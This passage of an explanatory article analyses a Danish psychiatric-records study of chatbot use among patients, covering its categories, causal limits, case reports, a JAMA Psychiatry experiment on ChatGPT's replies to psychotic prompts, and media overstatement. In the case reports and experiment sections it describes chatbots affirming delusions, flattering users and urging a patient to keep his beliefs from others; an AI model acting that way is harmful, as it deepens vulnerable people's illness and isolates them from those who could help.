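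The team could also have checked for this by mixing in notes about something else. They could have searched the same records for "Google" or "YouTube", drawn 126 patients at random from the results, and asked whether that use potentially contributed to symptoms. Patients with delusions search for evidence online, and patients with eating disorders look up calories, so some of them would have met the criterion. If 30% had met it, the same share as for chatbots, the criterion would mostly be detecting how ill people use any source of information. A much lower share would have suggested that the notes about chatbots were different.

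### Ten labels for 38 patients

Delusions were the dominant problem for eleven of the 38 patients, suicidality or self-harm for six, and an eating disorder for five. The other 16 were spread over seven categories with fewer than five patients each, including mania and compulsive symptoms.

| What the assessors saw in the notes | Patients | Share of the 126 |
|---|---|---|
| Potential harm | 38 | 30% |
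| – delusions | 11 | 9% |
| – suicidality or self-harm | 6 | 5% |
| – eating disorder | 5 | 4% |
| – seven other categories, fewer than five patients each | 16 in all | 13% |
| Seemingly constructive use | 32 | 25% |
| Practical use | 20 | 16% |

Delusions form the largest category, as Østergaard's hypothesis would suggest, but they account for only 11 of the 38 harmful cases (29%). Aarhus University's announcement that the negative consequences were "primarily" worsened delusions made the result sound more uniform than it was. The explanation that chatbots harm people by agreeing with their false beliefs applies less directly to most of the other 27 cases. It doesn't obviously account for calorie counting, for example, where a chatbot could do harm by giving accurate numbers.

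Giving each patient only one label also affects the counts. Someone in a manic episode who believes he has been chosen to lead the world has both mania and a delusion, but the table counts him under only one. More than 11 patients may therefore have had delusions, and more may have had mania than the table shows. Similarly, a severely depressed patient with suicidal thoughts could reasonably go under depression or suicidality. The group labelled patients' symptoms the same way in its earlier searches. Using one label keeps the table simple and makes the categories add up to 38, but hides combinations of symptoms.

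The study does not give exact numbers below five, because a very small count makes it easier for a relative or colleague to recognise a patient. The group had taken the same precaution in an earlier paper, *Monitoring of COVID-19 Pandemic-related Psychopathology using Machine Learning*, where Enevoldsen, Danielsen and colleagues left out of their graph every data point that stood for fewer than five cases.

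The precaution only works if more than one number is missing, because a reader could find a single missing number by subtracting the rest from the total. Here seven are missing. If each of the seven categories has between one and four patients and they add up to 16, there are 1,918 ways to distribute the patients, and mania could have anywhere from one to four.

Withholding small numbers also limits what the team could have said about the larger categories. Petrova describes the six patients under suicidality or self-harm as a mix of some whose suicidal thoughts a chatbot seemed to worsen and some who asked it about ways to injure themselves. It would help to know how many were in each group, since the first suggests an effect of the chatbot much more strongly than the second. But any division of six patients into two groups leaves at least one with fewer than five. The team could have reported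 how many of the 11 patients with delusions talked with a chatbot and how many merely had beliefs about one, but only if the split was five and six or all 11 belonged to one group.

The article also contains no case descriptions, again to protect patients, and this has led to some confusion in accounts of the study. Petrova, for instance, writes that five patients used chatbots to fixate on calorie counting, which is one of the examples Olsen and colleagues gave to explain their criterion. The five patients with an eating disorder may well have done this, but the article does not describe what any of them did. Readers have to trust the assessors on all 38, so the missing measure of agreement matters more than it would in a study that described its cases.

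### Age and sex

Women made up 52% of all 53,974 patients, 51% of the 126 with a matching note and 39% of the 38 potentially harmful cases. The groups' median ages were 27, 28 and 28.

The drop in the share of women from 52% to 39% is only weak evidence that men are more at risk, because it amounts to a difference of about five people. The group of 38 included 15 women, and it would have included about 20 if it had the same proportion of women as the full patient population. A random sample of 38 patients from that population would include 15 women or fewer about one time in twelve. The 95% confidence interval for the share of women runs from roughly 26% to 55%, which includes 52%.

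A comparison within the 126 patients is fairer, since staff had mentioned a chatbot for all of them. Of the 126, 64 were women, including 49 of the 88 patients without potential harm. That is 56%, compared with 39% of the patients with potential harm. This gap looks wider, but chance alone would produce one at least as large roughly one time in ten. If the assessors had judged three or four disputed patients differently, the gap could have shrunk considerably or grown.

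The categories make the share of women among the 38 patients even harder to interpret. Eating disorders are much more common among women than men, and the sex ratio varies across other conditions too. The share therefore depends on which illnesses were represented, as well as on any difference in how women and men respond to chatbots. One category has five patients and another has six, which is too few to separate these effects.

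The median ages are also uninformative. Patients with a matching note had a median age one year higher than the full population's 27, even though young people use chatbots more than older people do. The likely reason is that the full population includes many children and adolescents, some of them too young to be using ChatGPT, who lower its median. The adults in the Ukraine search had a mean age of 40, so a median of 27 would be hard to explain without a large number of patients under 18. The patients with a matching note could be mostly young adults while the full population contains many children and many people over 50, and the two medians would still be almost the same. The share of each age group with a matching note would be more informative.

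### The patients without apparent harm

The assessors also noted uses that seemed to help. According to the notes, 32 patients used a chatbot to learn about symptoms, as a kind of informal talk therapy or for company when they felt lonely. Another 20 used one for practical tasks in daily life.

Uses like the first group's are common outside psychiatry. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health. Some surveys covered the general population in Germany and the United Kingdom, and others only people in the United States who already used chatbots. There are few figures for patients. The study also describes ELIZA, a chatbot built long before ChatGPT, which picked out keywords and turned them into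 questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was surprised that users found it comforting, since it understood nothing they typed.

The label "seemingly constructive", given to 32 patients, is as tentative as "potentially harmful", given to 38, and neither count proves that chatbots helped or harmed anyone. A note might record that a lonely patient enjoys talking to ChatGPT in the evenings. That may help her through a difficult period, or it may gradually replace the friends she used to call, and a single note can't show which. A patient who talks to a chatbot about his illness might learn to recognise the early signs of a relapse, or he might find support for the idea that he doesn't need his medication. Østergaard is sceptical of chatbots as therapists, and told Aarhus University that their use for therapy or for teaching patients about their illness needs controlled trials as rigorous as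 those for other treatments.

The notes also can't show that chatbots help more often than they hurt, even though the 52 patients with constructive or practical uses outnumber the 38. A clinician has more reason to write down that a patient's delusions involve ChatGPT than that the patient used it to plan meals, so ordinary use is probably much more common than the 20 practical cases suggest. Harmful use may be undercounted too, because a patient may be happy to mention a chatbot that helps with letters to the council but keep quiet about one that he believes is in love with him.

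The article doesn't say whether a patient could belong to more than one group. If none did, the three groups contain 90 of the 126 patients, and the other 36 are not described. If the groups overlap, that number is higher, up to 88 if all the patients with constructive or practical uses were also among the 38. Some overlap seems likely, because the same use can both help and harm. For example, a lonely woman might find comfort in ChatGPT for months and then begin to believe that it sends her secret messages. If the assessors counted her only as a harmful case, the count of constructive uses is too low, and if they counted her twice, more than 36 patients are not described.

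A patient might fall outside all three groups for several ordinary reasons. A clinician may have noted that the patient mentioned ChatGPT without saying what he used it for, or that his brother had looked something up with it. The note may concern a chatbot on a company's website, or one that staff suggested but the patient never tried. The assessors may have found some notes too vague to classify. A fourth row for these patients, with a few words on what their notes contained, would have shown how often a mention of a chatbot had little significance.

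## Whether the notes can show that chatbots caused harm

The first limitation Olsen and colleagues list is that the descriptions in the notes are "by no means, evidence of a causal effect", because nobody knows what would have happened to the same patients without a chatbot.

A man with schizophrenia might spend his nights in April telling ChatGPT that his neighbours are plotting against him, then be admitted to hospital in May. The chatbot's effect on him is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. He might have stayed at home, been admitted in July, or been admitted on the same day in May. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so nobody can observe the difference. The same is true of every patient and every suspected cause. Researchers would normally use a comparison group to estimate the unobserved outcome, but a case series has none.

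Whether ChatGPT harmed the man also depends on what he would have done without it. He might have slept through those nights in April, or he might have spent them on an internet forum where strangers agreed with him about the neighbours. ChatGPT could have been worse for him than sleep but no worse than the forum.

### Four other ways to arrive at the same note

The first alternative is reverse causation, in which the symptom leads to the chatbot use. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gives an example in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*. One of his patients with bipolar disorder takes many showers when a manic episode begins. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not a cause of it. Heavy chatbot use could also be an early sign, because someone who is becoming manic sleeps little and wants to talk, and a chatbot will answer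 at any hour. A clinician could therefore correctly write that a patient is manic and has been on ChatGPT all night, even if the chatbot contributed nothing to the illness.

Reverse causation doesn't rule out harm. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads to intensive chatbot use, which then makes the illness worse. For example, a manic patient may talk to ChatGPT because he can't sleep, and the conversation may then keep him awake longer.

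Confounding means that a third factor causes both the chatbot use and the symptom. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a London patient who took about ten grams of dried magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in total over the next six nights. He also talked at length with ChatGPT, which told him that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness", and he refused an antipsychotic partly because of its advice. His doctors thought the drugs were a more likely cause than the conversation, but the conversation would look like an obvious cause to a reader who didn't know about the drugs and the lost sleep. In the Aarhus notes, the hidden factor could be stopped medication, a bereavement or months of isolation, and a note of a few sentences might mention none of them.

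A patient who uses a chatbot can also get worse by coincidence. Suppose a woman with recurrent depression has used ChatGPT for shopping lists since autumn. In February she relapses, as she has most winters.

Finally, the link may be somebody's opinion that staff wrote down. For example, a mother might phone the ward and say that her son was fine until he started using ChatGPT. She has read about such cases in the newspaper and doesn't know that he stopped taking his tablets a month ago. If a nurse records what she said and colleagues repeat it in two more notes, three notes will connect his illness with ChatGPT because of one phone call. The study counts patients, so the copies would not raise the total, but they would make this patient's case look better supported than it is.

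### How many cases coincidence could produce

A rough calculation with assumed figures shows that coincidence alone could produce notes that seem to link chatbots to harm. Suppose 40% of about 54,000 patients use chatbots, which makes 21,600 users, and 5% of those users get worse during the period for unrelated reasons, which makes 1,080. If staff write a suspicious-looking note for 1 in 100 of these 1,080 patients, about 11 cases would appear even if chatbots had harmed nobody.

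The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The 40% is probably too high, because the period began before ChatGPT existed, but the 5% is probably too low for people who were ill enough to need specialist psychiatric care at some point in nearly three years. If 20% of users got worse, the same calculation would give 43 cases, more than the 38 that the assessors found. With the original 5%, staff would have to write such a note about 1 in 28 of the patients who got worse to reach 38 cases.

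The last step of this argument is weak. Coincidence can explain why a patient got worse while she was using a chatbot, but not why the note describes the chatbot as part of the problem. All 126 patients with a matching note had been in contact with psychiatric services, and the assessors left out 88 of them. The woman with the shopping lists would have been among the 88. To meet the criterion, a patient's chatbot use had to have something to do with the symptom, for example because he discussed his delusion with ChatGPT. Coincidence alone would also require that the patient happened to use the chatbot for the very thing that was getting worse.

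Reverse causation would also make patients' chats match their delusions, because people talk to chatbots about what is on their minds. A man who believes that his neighbours are plotting against him will bring up the neighbours. Suppose staff would write "discusses his delusions with ChatGPT" about 5 in 100 patients whose delusions the chatbot had strengthened, and about the same share of patients who had merely brought their delusions to the chatbot. The note would then not help distinguish the two groups. The way the assessors selected cases is a reasonable response to the possibility of coincidence, but it does not address reverse causation or most kinds of confounding.

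### What would make a single case convincing

Doctors sometimes conclude without a comparison group that a drug caused a reaction in a particular patient. They look for several kinds of evidence, most of which have an equivalent for chatbots.

| Evidence | What it would look like | Could a note of a few sentences supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Heavy use began before the first symptoms | Sometimes, if staff recorded when each began |
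| Dose | The belief grew firmer in weeks of heavier use | Rarely |
| Improvement after stopping | The patient got better with no other change in treatment | Rarely, because staff usually change several things at once |
| Return on resuming | Symptoms came back when the patient started again | Only if staff wrote about both periods |
| Other causes excluded | No drugs, lost sleep or earlier episodes | In part |
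| Chat logs | Dated replies that endorse the belief | Only if a clinician read the log and described it |

Stopping and resuming a drug is an especially informative test of its effects, because the patient can be compared with himself. The method works less well for psychosis, which also comes and goes by itself. The London patient's care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT", and he improved over the next two weeks. But in those weeks he also took an antipsychotic, began to sleep again and had no access to magic mushrooms, so his improvement is weak evidence that the chatbot had harmed him.

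Most of the 126 patients had only one matching note, which can hardly show a change over time. The assessors judged only the matching notes, although the rest of each patient's record was in the same system. The full records for the 38 potentially harmful cases came to about 7,500 notes. Reading them would often have shown whether a patient had stopped his medication, had used drugs or had had similar episodes before chatbots existed.

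### Two patients whose doctors read the chats

In August 2026 Østergaard and a Danish patient's psychiatrist published a much fuller account of that patient's case. He was a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness, and he had been using ChatGPT for ordinary tasks while writing his master's thesis. About three months before he went into hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer impressed him, and he began to write to the chatbot much more. Over the next four weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement, which he and ChatGPT called "the Herd". He thought he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from the tariffs that the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT's replies supported these ideas and urged him to keep them from people who would not understand.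 He spent two days wandering the grounds of the Danish parliament and wrote to several politicians before his family took him to the emergency department.

This case has several of the items in the table. The intense use began before his family noticed any change in him. He took no drugs and drank little. His smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night, although his family remembered him sleeping less at first. His psychiatrist read the whole log. Seven months after leaving hospital, the man had no symptoms and was working full time, although he had never taken the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed.

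There are still gaps in the evidence that the chatbot caused his illness. A close relative was dying, both of his parents had recently become seriously ill, and a foot injury kept him from exercising. Mania also often begins in a person's twenties without any chatbot use, and giving a program 200 pages of his diary could itself have been an early sign of a changing mood. It is also unclear whether stopping ChatGPT helped him. He kept writing to it on the ward, where staff saw his delusions weaken, but he later said that he had still been psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get out. The report doesn't give the date he stopped using it.

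The patient is certain that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT. The two doctors write that they fully agree, but acknowledge in the same discussion that they do not know what would have happened without it. Their agreement is a clinical judgement by people who know the case well, and one of them had proposed the hypothesis three years earlier. The patient came forward after reading a newspaper article about delusions and chatbots. None of this makes him wrong, but a man who had recovered and saw no connection to chatbots would not have contacted the journalist.

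The case also shows how much a short note can leave out. The patient told the emergency staff that some of his ideas had developed while he was writing to ChatGPT, and nobody asked him more about it. A clinical note with that one remark would be roughly what the Aarhus assessors had to work with. His psychiatrist learned how grandiose his thinking had been only months later, by reading the chat log, and this settled the diagnosis as a manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

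*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from UCSF that had more possible causes. Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional, had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took a stimulant, but had never been psychotic. After 36 hours awake on call, she began using ChatGPT and asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years before, had left behind a digital version of himself. At first it warned her that no program could replace him. After another sleepless night of questions, ChatGPT was telling her "You're not crazy" and that she was "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital.

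Her case includes something close to a test of stopping and resuming chatbot use. In hospital she received antipsychotics and stopped the stimulant, her delusions went away, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she went back to ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep on a flight, she became psychotic again. Nobody can tell which of these four changes mattered. In *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) summarise this as a relapse after she stopped antipsychotics and went back to the chatbot, but leave out the stimulant and the lost sleep.

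The chats from the second episode are weaker evidence against the chatbot than those from the first. By then she was using a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the delusions returned largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this fits a role for chatbots that is "more coincidental than causal". They are firmer about the first episode, where they concluded from the logs that ChatGPT had helped the delusion to form, unlike a television that a patient believes is sending him messages. The chatbot's replies did encourage her, but we can't tell from the logs whether she would have stayed well if they had been less encouraging.

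### Catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object

Asking whether a chatbot caused a person's psychosis can mean several things. Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and the psychiatrist John Torous have proposed four roles that a chatbot can play in psychosis. Torous explains them in Harvard's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* Each role implies a different guess about what would have happened without the chatbot.

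| Role | Example | Likely course without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | A person who was not likely to become psychotic starts using a chatbot and develops symptoms | No psychosis, or none at that time |
| Amplifier | A patient is managing a known illness well until a make-believe romance with a chatbot keeps her awake at night | A milder illness, or a later relapse |
| Co-author | A teenager plans to kill the British queen, and a chatbot encourages him until he breaks into Windsor Castle in 2021 | Perhaps the same beliefs, but no attempt |
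| Object | A person who is developing schizophrenia comes to believe that the chatbot has supernatural powers | The same illness with a different theme |

The last row matters most for the Aarhus study, because the study's criterion for potential harm included delusions about a chatbot. Torous expects the person in that example to keep developing schizophrenia even if someone takes the chatbot away. The 11 patients with delusions could include people like this, whose illness should not be attributed to a chatbot.

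Few of the 38 are likely to be catalyst cases. Østergaard's report on the Danish man describes the earlier series as cases of potential worsening of existing illness. The records would also include first-episode patients who reached the region's psychiatric services, but the published categories don't separate first episodes from relapses.

Torous is comfortable saying that catalyst cases are very rare. When he first read about "AI psychosis", he expected a wave of patients in his clinic, but it never came. Its absence is useful evidence against an epidemic, but that evidence depends on patients mentioning the chatbot and staff taking an interest. The Danish man mentioned his chatbot in an emergency department, and the staff did not follow up.

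Clinicians also cannot use the four roles to determine whether a chatbot caused harm in a given case. Calling a chatbot an amplifier implies that the patient would have been less ill without it, so a clinician must answer the causal question before choosing that label. The roles can also overlap. A man might at first only believe that ChatGPT is conscious, then stay up every night talking to it and get worse from the lost sleep.

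### How ChatGPT answered psychotic statements

Experiments on chatbots avoid reverse causation, because the researchers decide what the chatbot receives. Elaine Shen, Amandeep Jutla of Columbia University and their colleagues ran one for *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, which JAMA Psychiatry published in March 2026. They wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might type. Each reflected one of five symptom groups from a standard clinical interview: unusual beliefs, suspiciousness, grandiosity, disturbed perception and disorganised communication. For each statement, they also wrote a control of similar length and structure without the psychotic content.

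On 28 and 29 August 2025, Shen and colleagues entered all 158 prompts once, each in a fresh session, into three versions of ChatGPT: the free version, the paid GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o. Two clinicians rated each of the 474 replies as 0 (completely appropriate), 1 (somewhat appropriate) or 2 (completely inappropriate). Where the ratings differed, the team rounded the average down, as they explain with their published ratings, so doubtful cases went in ChatGPT's favour. The raters did not know which version had written a reply, but they could see whether the prompt was psychotic because they needed to read it to judge the reply.

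All three versions did much worse on the psychotic prompts. The team analysed each version separately and expressed the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a worse rating for psychotic prompts with the odds for controls:

| Version | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 43.4 | 18.4 to 112.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.2 | 6.1 to 37.2 |
| GPT-5 | 9.1 | 4.2 to 21.0 |

For the free version, the preprint emphasised a figure of 26, from an analysis that put all three versions into one statistical model. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports 43, from the separate analysis of the same replies.

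Both figures, 26 and 43, are ratios of odds, not of probabilities. The first is usually reported as if a poor reply were 26 times as likely, including in the headline of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. Suppose 5% of control prompts got a poor reply. Twenty-six times that share would be 130%, which is impossible. Multiplying the odds of 5 to 95 by 26 gives 130 to 95, or a probability of about 58%. Poor replies would then be nearly 12 times as common, which is still a very large difference.

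The experiment supports the first half of Østergaard's proposed mechanism, that ChatGPT often handles psychotic statements badly. It did not test the second half, that bad replies strengthen a patient's delusion, because no patients took part. Also, a single rating covered whether a reply recognised the problem, avoided reinforcing it, conveyed some urgency and pointed to help. A bland answer that ignored the symptoms could therefore score badly without endorsing anything. The team plans to test these criteria separately. In an exploratory analysis, prompts with grandiose or disorganised content got worse replies than prompts with delusions did.

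The Aarhus search ended in June 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, so none of the 38 patients could have been using it when staff wrote about them. GPT-4o is the closest match for the later part of the search period.

Single prompts are also unlike the conversations in the case reports, which went on for weeks. Jutla told Dolan that the experiment may underestimate the problem, because these models tend to perform worse in long conversations. That seems to depend on the model. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) tested models at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116 turns of a conversation about living in a simulated reality, according to 404 Media. It concluded that short tests underestimate the danger of some models and miss that others become safer as the conversation goes on. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) summarises another test, in which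 every model went along with simulated delusions to some degree, and on average the models suggested help in only about 40% of the turns that called for it. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

These results make it more plausible that chatbots caused harm, since a program that often affirms delusions is more likely to cause harm than one that never does. But they can't establish how many of the 38 patients a chatbot harmed.

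### From "compatible with" to "can cause"

Descriptions of the findings became stronger outside the journal. The article concludes that its results support the notion that chatbot use "may have a negative impact" on patients with mental illness. It goes further in one sentence, where Olsen and colleagues write that some patients "would likely benefit from reduced/no use" of chatbots. The notes don't show what would happen if those patients used chatbots less or stopped.

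Aarhus University used "may worsen" in the headline of its announcement, then wrote that the study shows that patients who use chatbots risk getting worse. Further down, it refers to delusions "likely worsened" by the patients' interactions with chatbots, though the assessors had judged only that a contribution was possible. The researchers' caution about causation comes about halfway through, so a reader who stops before then will get a different impression of what they found.

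News reports varied in how strongly they claimed that chatbots caused harm, sometimes within a single article. Petrova used "links" in her headline but wrote in the text that interactions with chatbots had reinforced false beliefs and encouraged self-harm. The headline of Harrison Dupré's *Chatbot Use Can Cause Mental Illness to Get Worse, Research Finds* claims causation, but the text mostly uses "appeared to". Gioino (2026) wrote in Fortune's *Chatbots are 'constantly validating everything' even when you're suicidal* that the research "measures how dangerous AI psychosis really is" and found an increase in suicidal thoughts. The study measured neither danger nor any change in suicidal thoughts. The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?* told its readers, who are doctors, that chatbots "were reinforcing delusions and hallucinations", but hallucinations are not among the study's ten categories.

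Harrison Dupré and Gioino also both write that, according to the study, intensive or prolonged use is especially harmful. The study mentions this in its introduction, where it summarises earlier anecdotes, but its results contain no figures on how long or how often the 38 patients used a chatbot. The phrase "severe or even fatal", which Harrison Dupré gives as one of the team's findings, comes from the same introductory passage.

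The strongest claim that chatbots caused harm appears in AI-generated text in OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. It states that chatbot use "has directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides, and that the study offers evidence of "realized harm, not just potential risk". This is the opposite of what the Aarhus researchers wrote. Academic writers also dropped the qualification. Olisaeloka and colleagues, who are otherwise careful about causation, describe the 38 patients as having "documented harmful impacts of chatbot use".

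Journalists seem to be more careful when they write about individual cases. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, examined 71 news articles about people who had come to harm. The most common causal word was "alleged", used in 33 of the 61 reports with data on causal wording, although only one report relied on police or medical documents. Many such stories involve lawsuits, which gives editors a legal reason to insist on "alleged" that they don't have when summarizing a journal article.

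### Whether to act before there is proof

Østergaard thinks doctors and governments should act before causation is settled. He told Aarhus University that "we now know enough" to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and he urges caution. He also wants clinicians to ask patients how they use chatbots and what happens as a result. On regulation, he argues that it is too risky to let companies keep deciding for themselves whether their products are safe enough. Governments took about twenty years to begin regulating social media for its effects on young people's mental health, and he sees the same delay starting again with chatbots.

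The case for caution is that failing to prevent harm can be much worse than taking an unnecessary precaution. Suppose a psychiatrist advises a patient with bipolar disorder to stop talking to ChatGPT at night. If the chatbot would have set off a relapse, the advice prevents it. If not, the patient has lost some company for nothing. If a relapse is 19 times as bad as losing that company, the advice is worth giving when the chance of preventing one is above 5%. Doctors routinely make decisions this way, and few people would want them to wait for a randomised trial before telling a manic patient to put the phone away and sleep.

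But the balance of benefit and harm can be different for another patient. A lonely man with stable schizophrenia may have hardly anyone else to talk to, so he would lose much more by giving up chatbots. A general recommendation therefore needs an estimate of the benefits as well as the harm. The assessors found 32 patients whose chatbot use seemed constructive, against 38 with potential harm. The psychiatrist Thomas Insel told Gioino that nobody knows how much chatbots have helped people, and pointed out that most of those who could be in mental health care are not.

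The study also offers little support for singling out schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. The article groups the 38 patients by main symptom, not by diagnosis, and doesn't compare how often patients with different diagnoses came to harm. Østergaard's warning about these two illnesses draws more on the proposed mechanism and on individual cases. That may well be enough for advising patients, but "we now know enough" makes the evidence sound more settled than it is.

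His standards for benefit and harm also differ. He wants controlled trials before anybody uses chatbots as therapy, but accepts much weaker evidence as grounds for a warning. Medicine has long treated new drugs this way, and this is clearly right for a product that a company sells as a treatment. It is less clear whether the same standards suit a general-purpose chatbot, because people already use it for comfort without a prescription or a promise from the manufacturer.

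How much proof a regulation needs depends on what it would require. Au Yeung and colleagues stress that nobody has established a causal relationship, but they still recommend that developers test models for sycophancy and for reinforcing delusions before release, and that harm be monitored afterwards. Such rules make sense as long as serious harm is plausible, and the case reports and experiments are enough to show that it is. Monitoring would also produce some of the missing evidence. Barring people with a psychotic illness from using chatbots altogether would need a much stronger case, including some idea of how many relapses it would prevent and what patients who use chatbots without trouble would lose.

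## Why 38 patients in 54,000 is not a rate of harm

Dividing the 38 potentially harmful cases by all 53,974 patients gives 0.07%, or one patient in 1,420. Dividing them by the 126 patients with a matching note gives 30%, more than 400 times as much. Neither figure is a rate of harm. A chatbot company would be misreading the study if it quoted the first to suggest that its product is nearly harmless to psychiatric patients, as would a campaigner who quoted the second to suggest that it harms almost a third of them.

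### What the two percentages would have to mean

Prevalence is the share of a defined group that has a condition during a period. The 0.07% would be a prevalence if somebody had examined all 53,974 patients for harm from chatbots. Nobody did, so calculating 0.07% means counting every patient without a note about chatbots as unharmed.

The denominator isn't limited to chatbot users, either. Most people, including a psychiatrist advising a patient, would want to know the risk among users. If 30% of the patients used a chatbot, the 38 cases would be 0.23% of users. Staff also had far more chances to notice harm in some patients than in others.

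The 95% confidence interval for 38 out of 53,974 runs from about 0.05% to 0.10%, but it accounts only for chance. If every patient had the same small probability of becoming a recorded case, an expected number anywhere between about 27 and 52 could plausibly have produced a count of 38. The interval doesn't account for patients who said nothing, notes that staff never wrote, or cases that the assessors misjudged. A similar study with a hundred times as many patients and cases would narrow the interval to between 0.068% and 0.073%, but its count would still miss the same kinds of patients.

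The 30% is not a rate of harm among all the patients who used chatbots, because the 126 patients were not a random sample of them. They were patients whose chatbot use a clinician thought worth writing down, and trouble is one of the main reasons clinicians write something down. A study of drinking based only on emergency department notes would overestimate the share of drinkers with head injuries for the same reason. If the 126 had been a random sample, the 30% would estimate the rate of harm, with an interval of about 23% to 39%.

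### From harm to a count of 38

A patient has to pass through several steps to be counted correctly. She uses a chatbot, the chatbot harms her, she tells staff, somebody writes it down, the note contains a search term, and both assessors agree that it meets the criterion. Some patients drop out at each step. As a formula:

38 = N × P(use) × P(harm) × P(tell) × P(write) × P(match) × P(agree) + F

N is 53,974, and each P is the probability that a patient who has passed all the earlier steps also passes that one. F is the number of false positives, patients the assessors counted even though a chatbot had not harmed them. Olsen and colleagues report N and the 38 but none of the other seven quantities, so many combinations of values would give 38.

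The following table shows two of them. All the percentages are assumptions. For simplicity, telling and writing share one row, the assessors accept every true case the search finds, and there are no false positives.

| Step | Low-harm scenario | High-harm scenario |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 53,974 | 53,974 |
| Use a chatbot | 30%: 16,192 | 50%: 26,987 |
| Come to harm from it | 1%: 162 | 10%: about 2,700 |
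| Tell staff, who write it down | 25%: 40 | 1.5%: 40 |
| Have a note that matches a search term | 94%: 38 | 94%: 38 |

Chatbots harm 0.3% of all patients in the low-harm scenario and 5% in the high-harm scenario, yet the assessors find 38 cases in both. Allowing for chance, the number of harmed patients would be between about 115 and 220 in the low-harm scenario and between about 1,900 and 3,700 in the high-harm one. That uncertainty is small compared with the 17-fold gap between the scenarios. Because such different rates of harm can produce the same count, the 0.013% from a similar record search at Vanderbilt in the United States doesn't show that American patients came to less harm than Danish ones.

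Using a single percentage for each step also ignores differences between patients. A man in a manic episode may tell every nurse on the ward about his project with ChatGPT, while a woman who believes a chatbot is protecting her from surveillance has a reason to keep quiet. If staff record half of the cases like his and 1% of the cases like hers, the counts won't even show which kind of harm is more common.

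### How much more often staff record harmful use

Suppose all 88 patients who had a matching note but no apparent harm used a chatbot, and that the search also found 94% of the notes about harmless use. In the low-harm scenario, staff would then have recorded the chatbot use of 25% of the users who were harmed and about 0.6% of those who were not. They would have been about 43 times as likely to record harmful use as harmless use. In the high-harm scenario, they would have been about four times as likely.

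If this ratio is *r*, the share of chatbot users whose use was potentially harmful is (38/*r*) / (38/*r* + 88). The total number of users cancels out.

| How many times as likely staff are to record harmful use | Share of users with potentially harmful use |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 46% |
| Equally likely | 30% |
| 4 times | 10% |
| 10 times | 4% |
| 43 times | 1% |
| 100 times | 0.4% |

The 30% figure is therefore correct only if staff are equally likely to record harmful and harmless use, which is hard to believe. Clinicians have little reason to record ordinary use, so a ratio of four seems modest. Even a ratio of 43 isn't absurd, because a patient who gets worse may spend weeks on a ward, where staff write about him every day. The ratio could be below one only if patients hid harmful use so well that it outweighed the staff's greater interest in it. Nobody has measured the ratio,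 and even with the right value the table would give only the share of users who meet the study's loose criterion, not the share whom chatbots harmed.

### How many psychiatric patients use chatbots

Surveys give a fairly good estimate of the first step in the chain. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* has the most useful design, because the German clinic asked new patients as they arrived rather than calling for volunteers. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it registered 1,048 adults, of whom 812 answered whether they had ever consulted a chatbot about mental health. Of those who answered, 245 (30%) said they had. A statistical model based on age, sex and diagnosis predicted almost the same share among those who left the question blank. Use fell steeply with age, from 46% of patients under 30 to 10% of those aged 60 or over. The clinic mainly sees people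 with depression, anxiety, eating disorders, trauma and physical symptoms linked to psychological distress, so its figures are a poor guide to patients with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

An open survey in the Netherlands gave a somewhat higher figure. MIND, the Dutch umbrella organisation for people with mental health problems, recruited participants for *Zorgelijk of kansrijk?* (2025) through its panel, newsletters and social media in September 2025. Of 771 people with current or past mental health problems, 38% had used generative AI to talk about them, as had 42% of those in care at the time. People with strong feelings about AI are more likely to answer an open survey, which probably raised the figure, although the participants' average age of 49 would have lowered it.

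The Aarhus study also included many young patients. McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026). Of these, 19% had asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The figure was 28% among those who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months.

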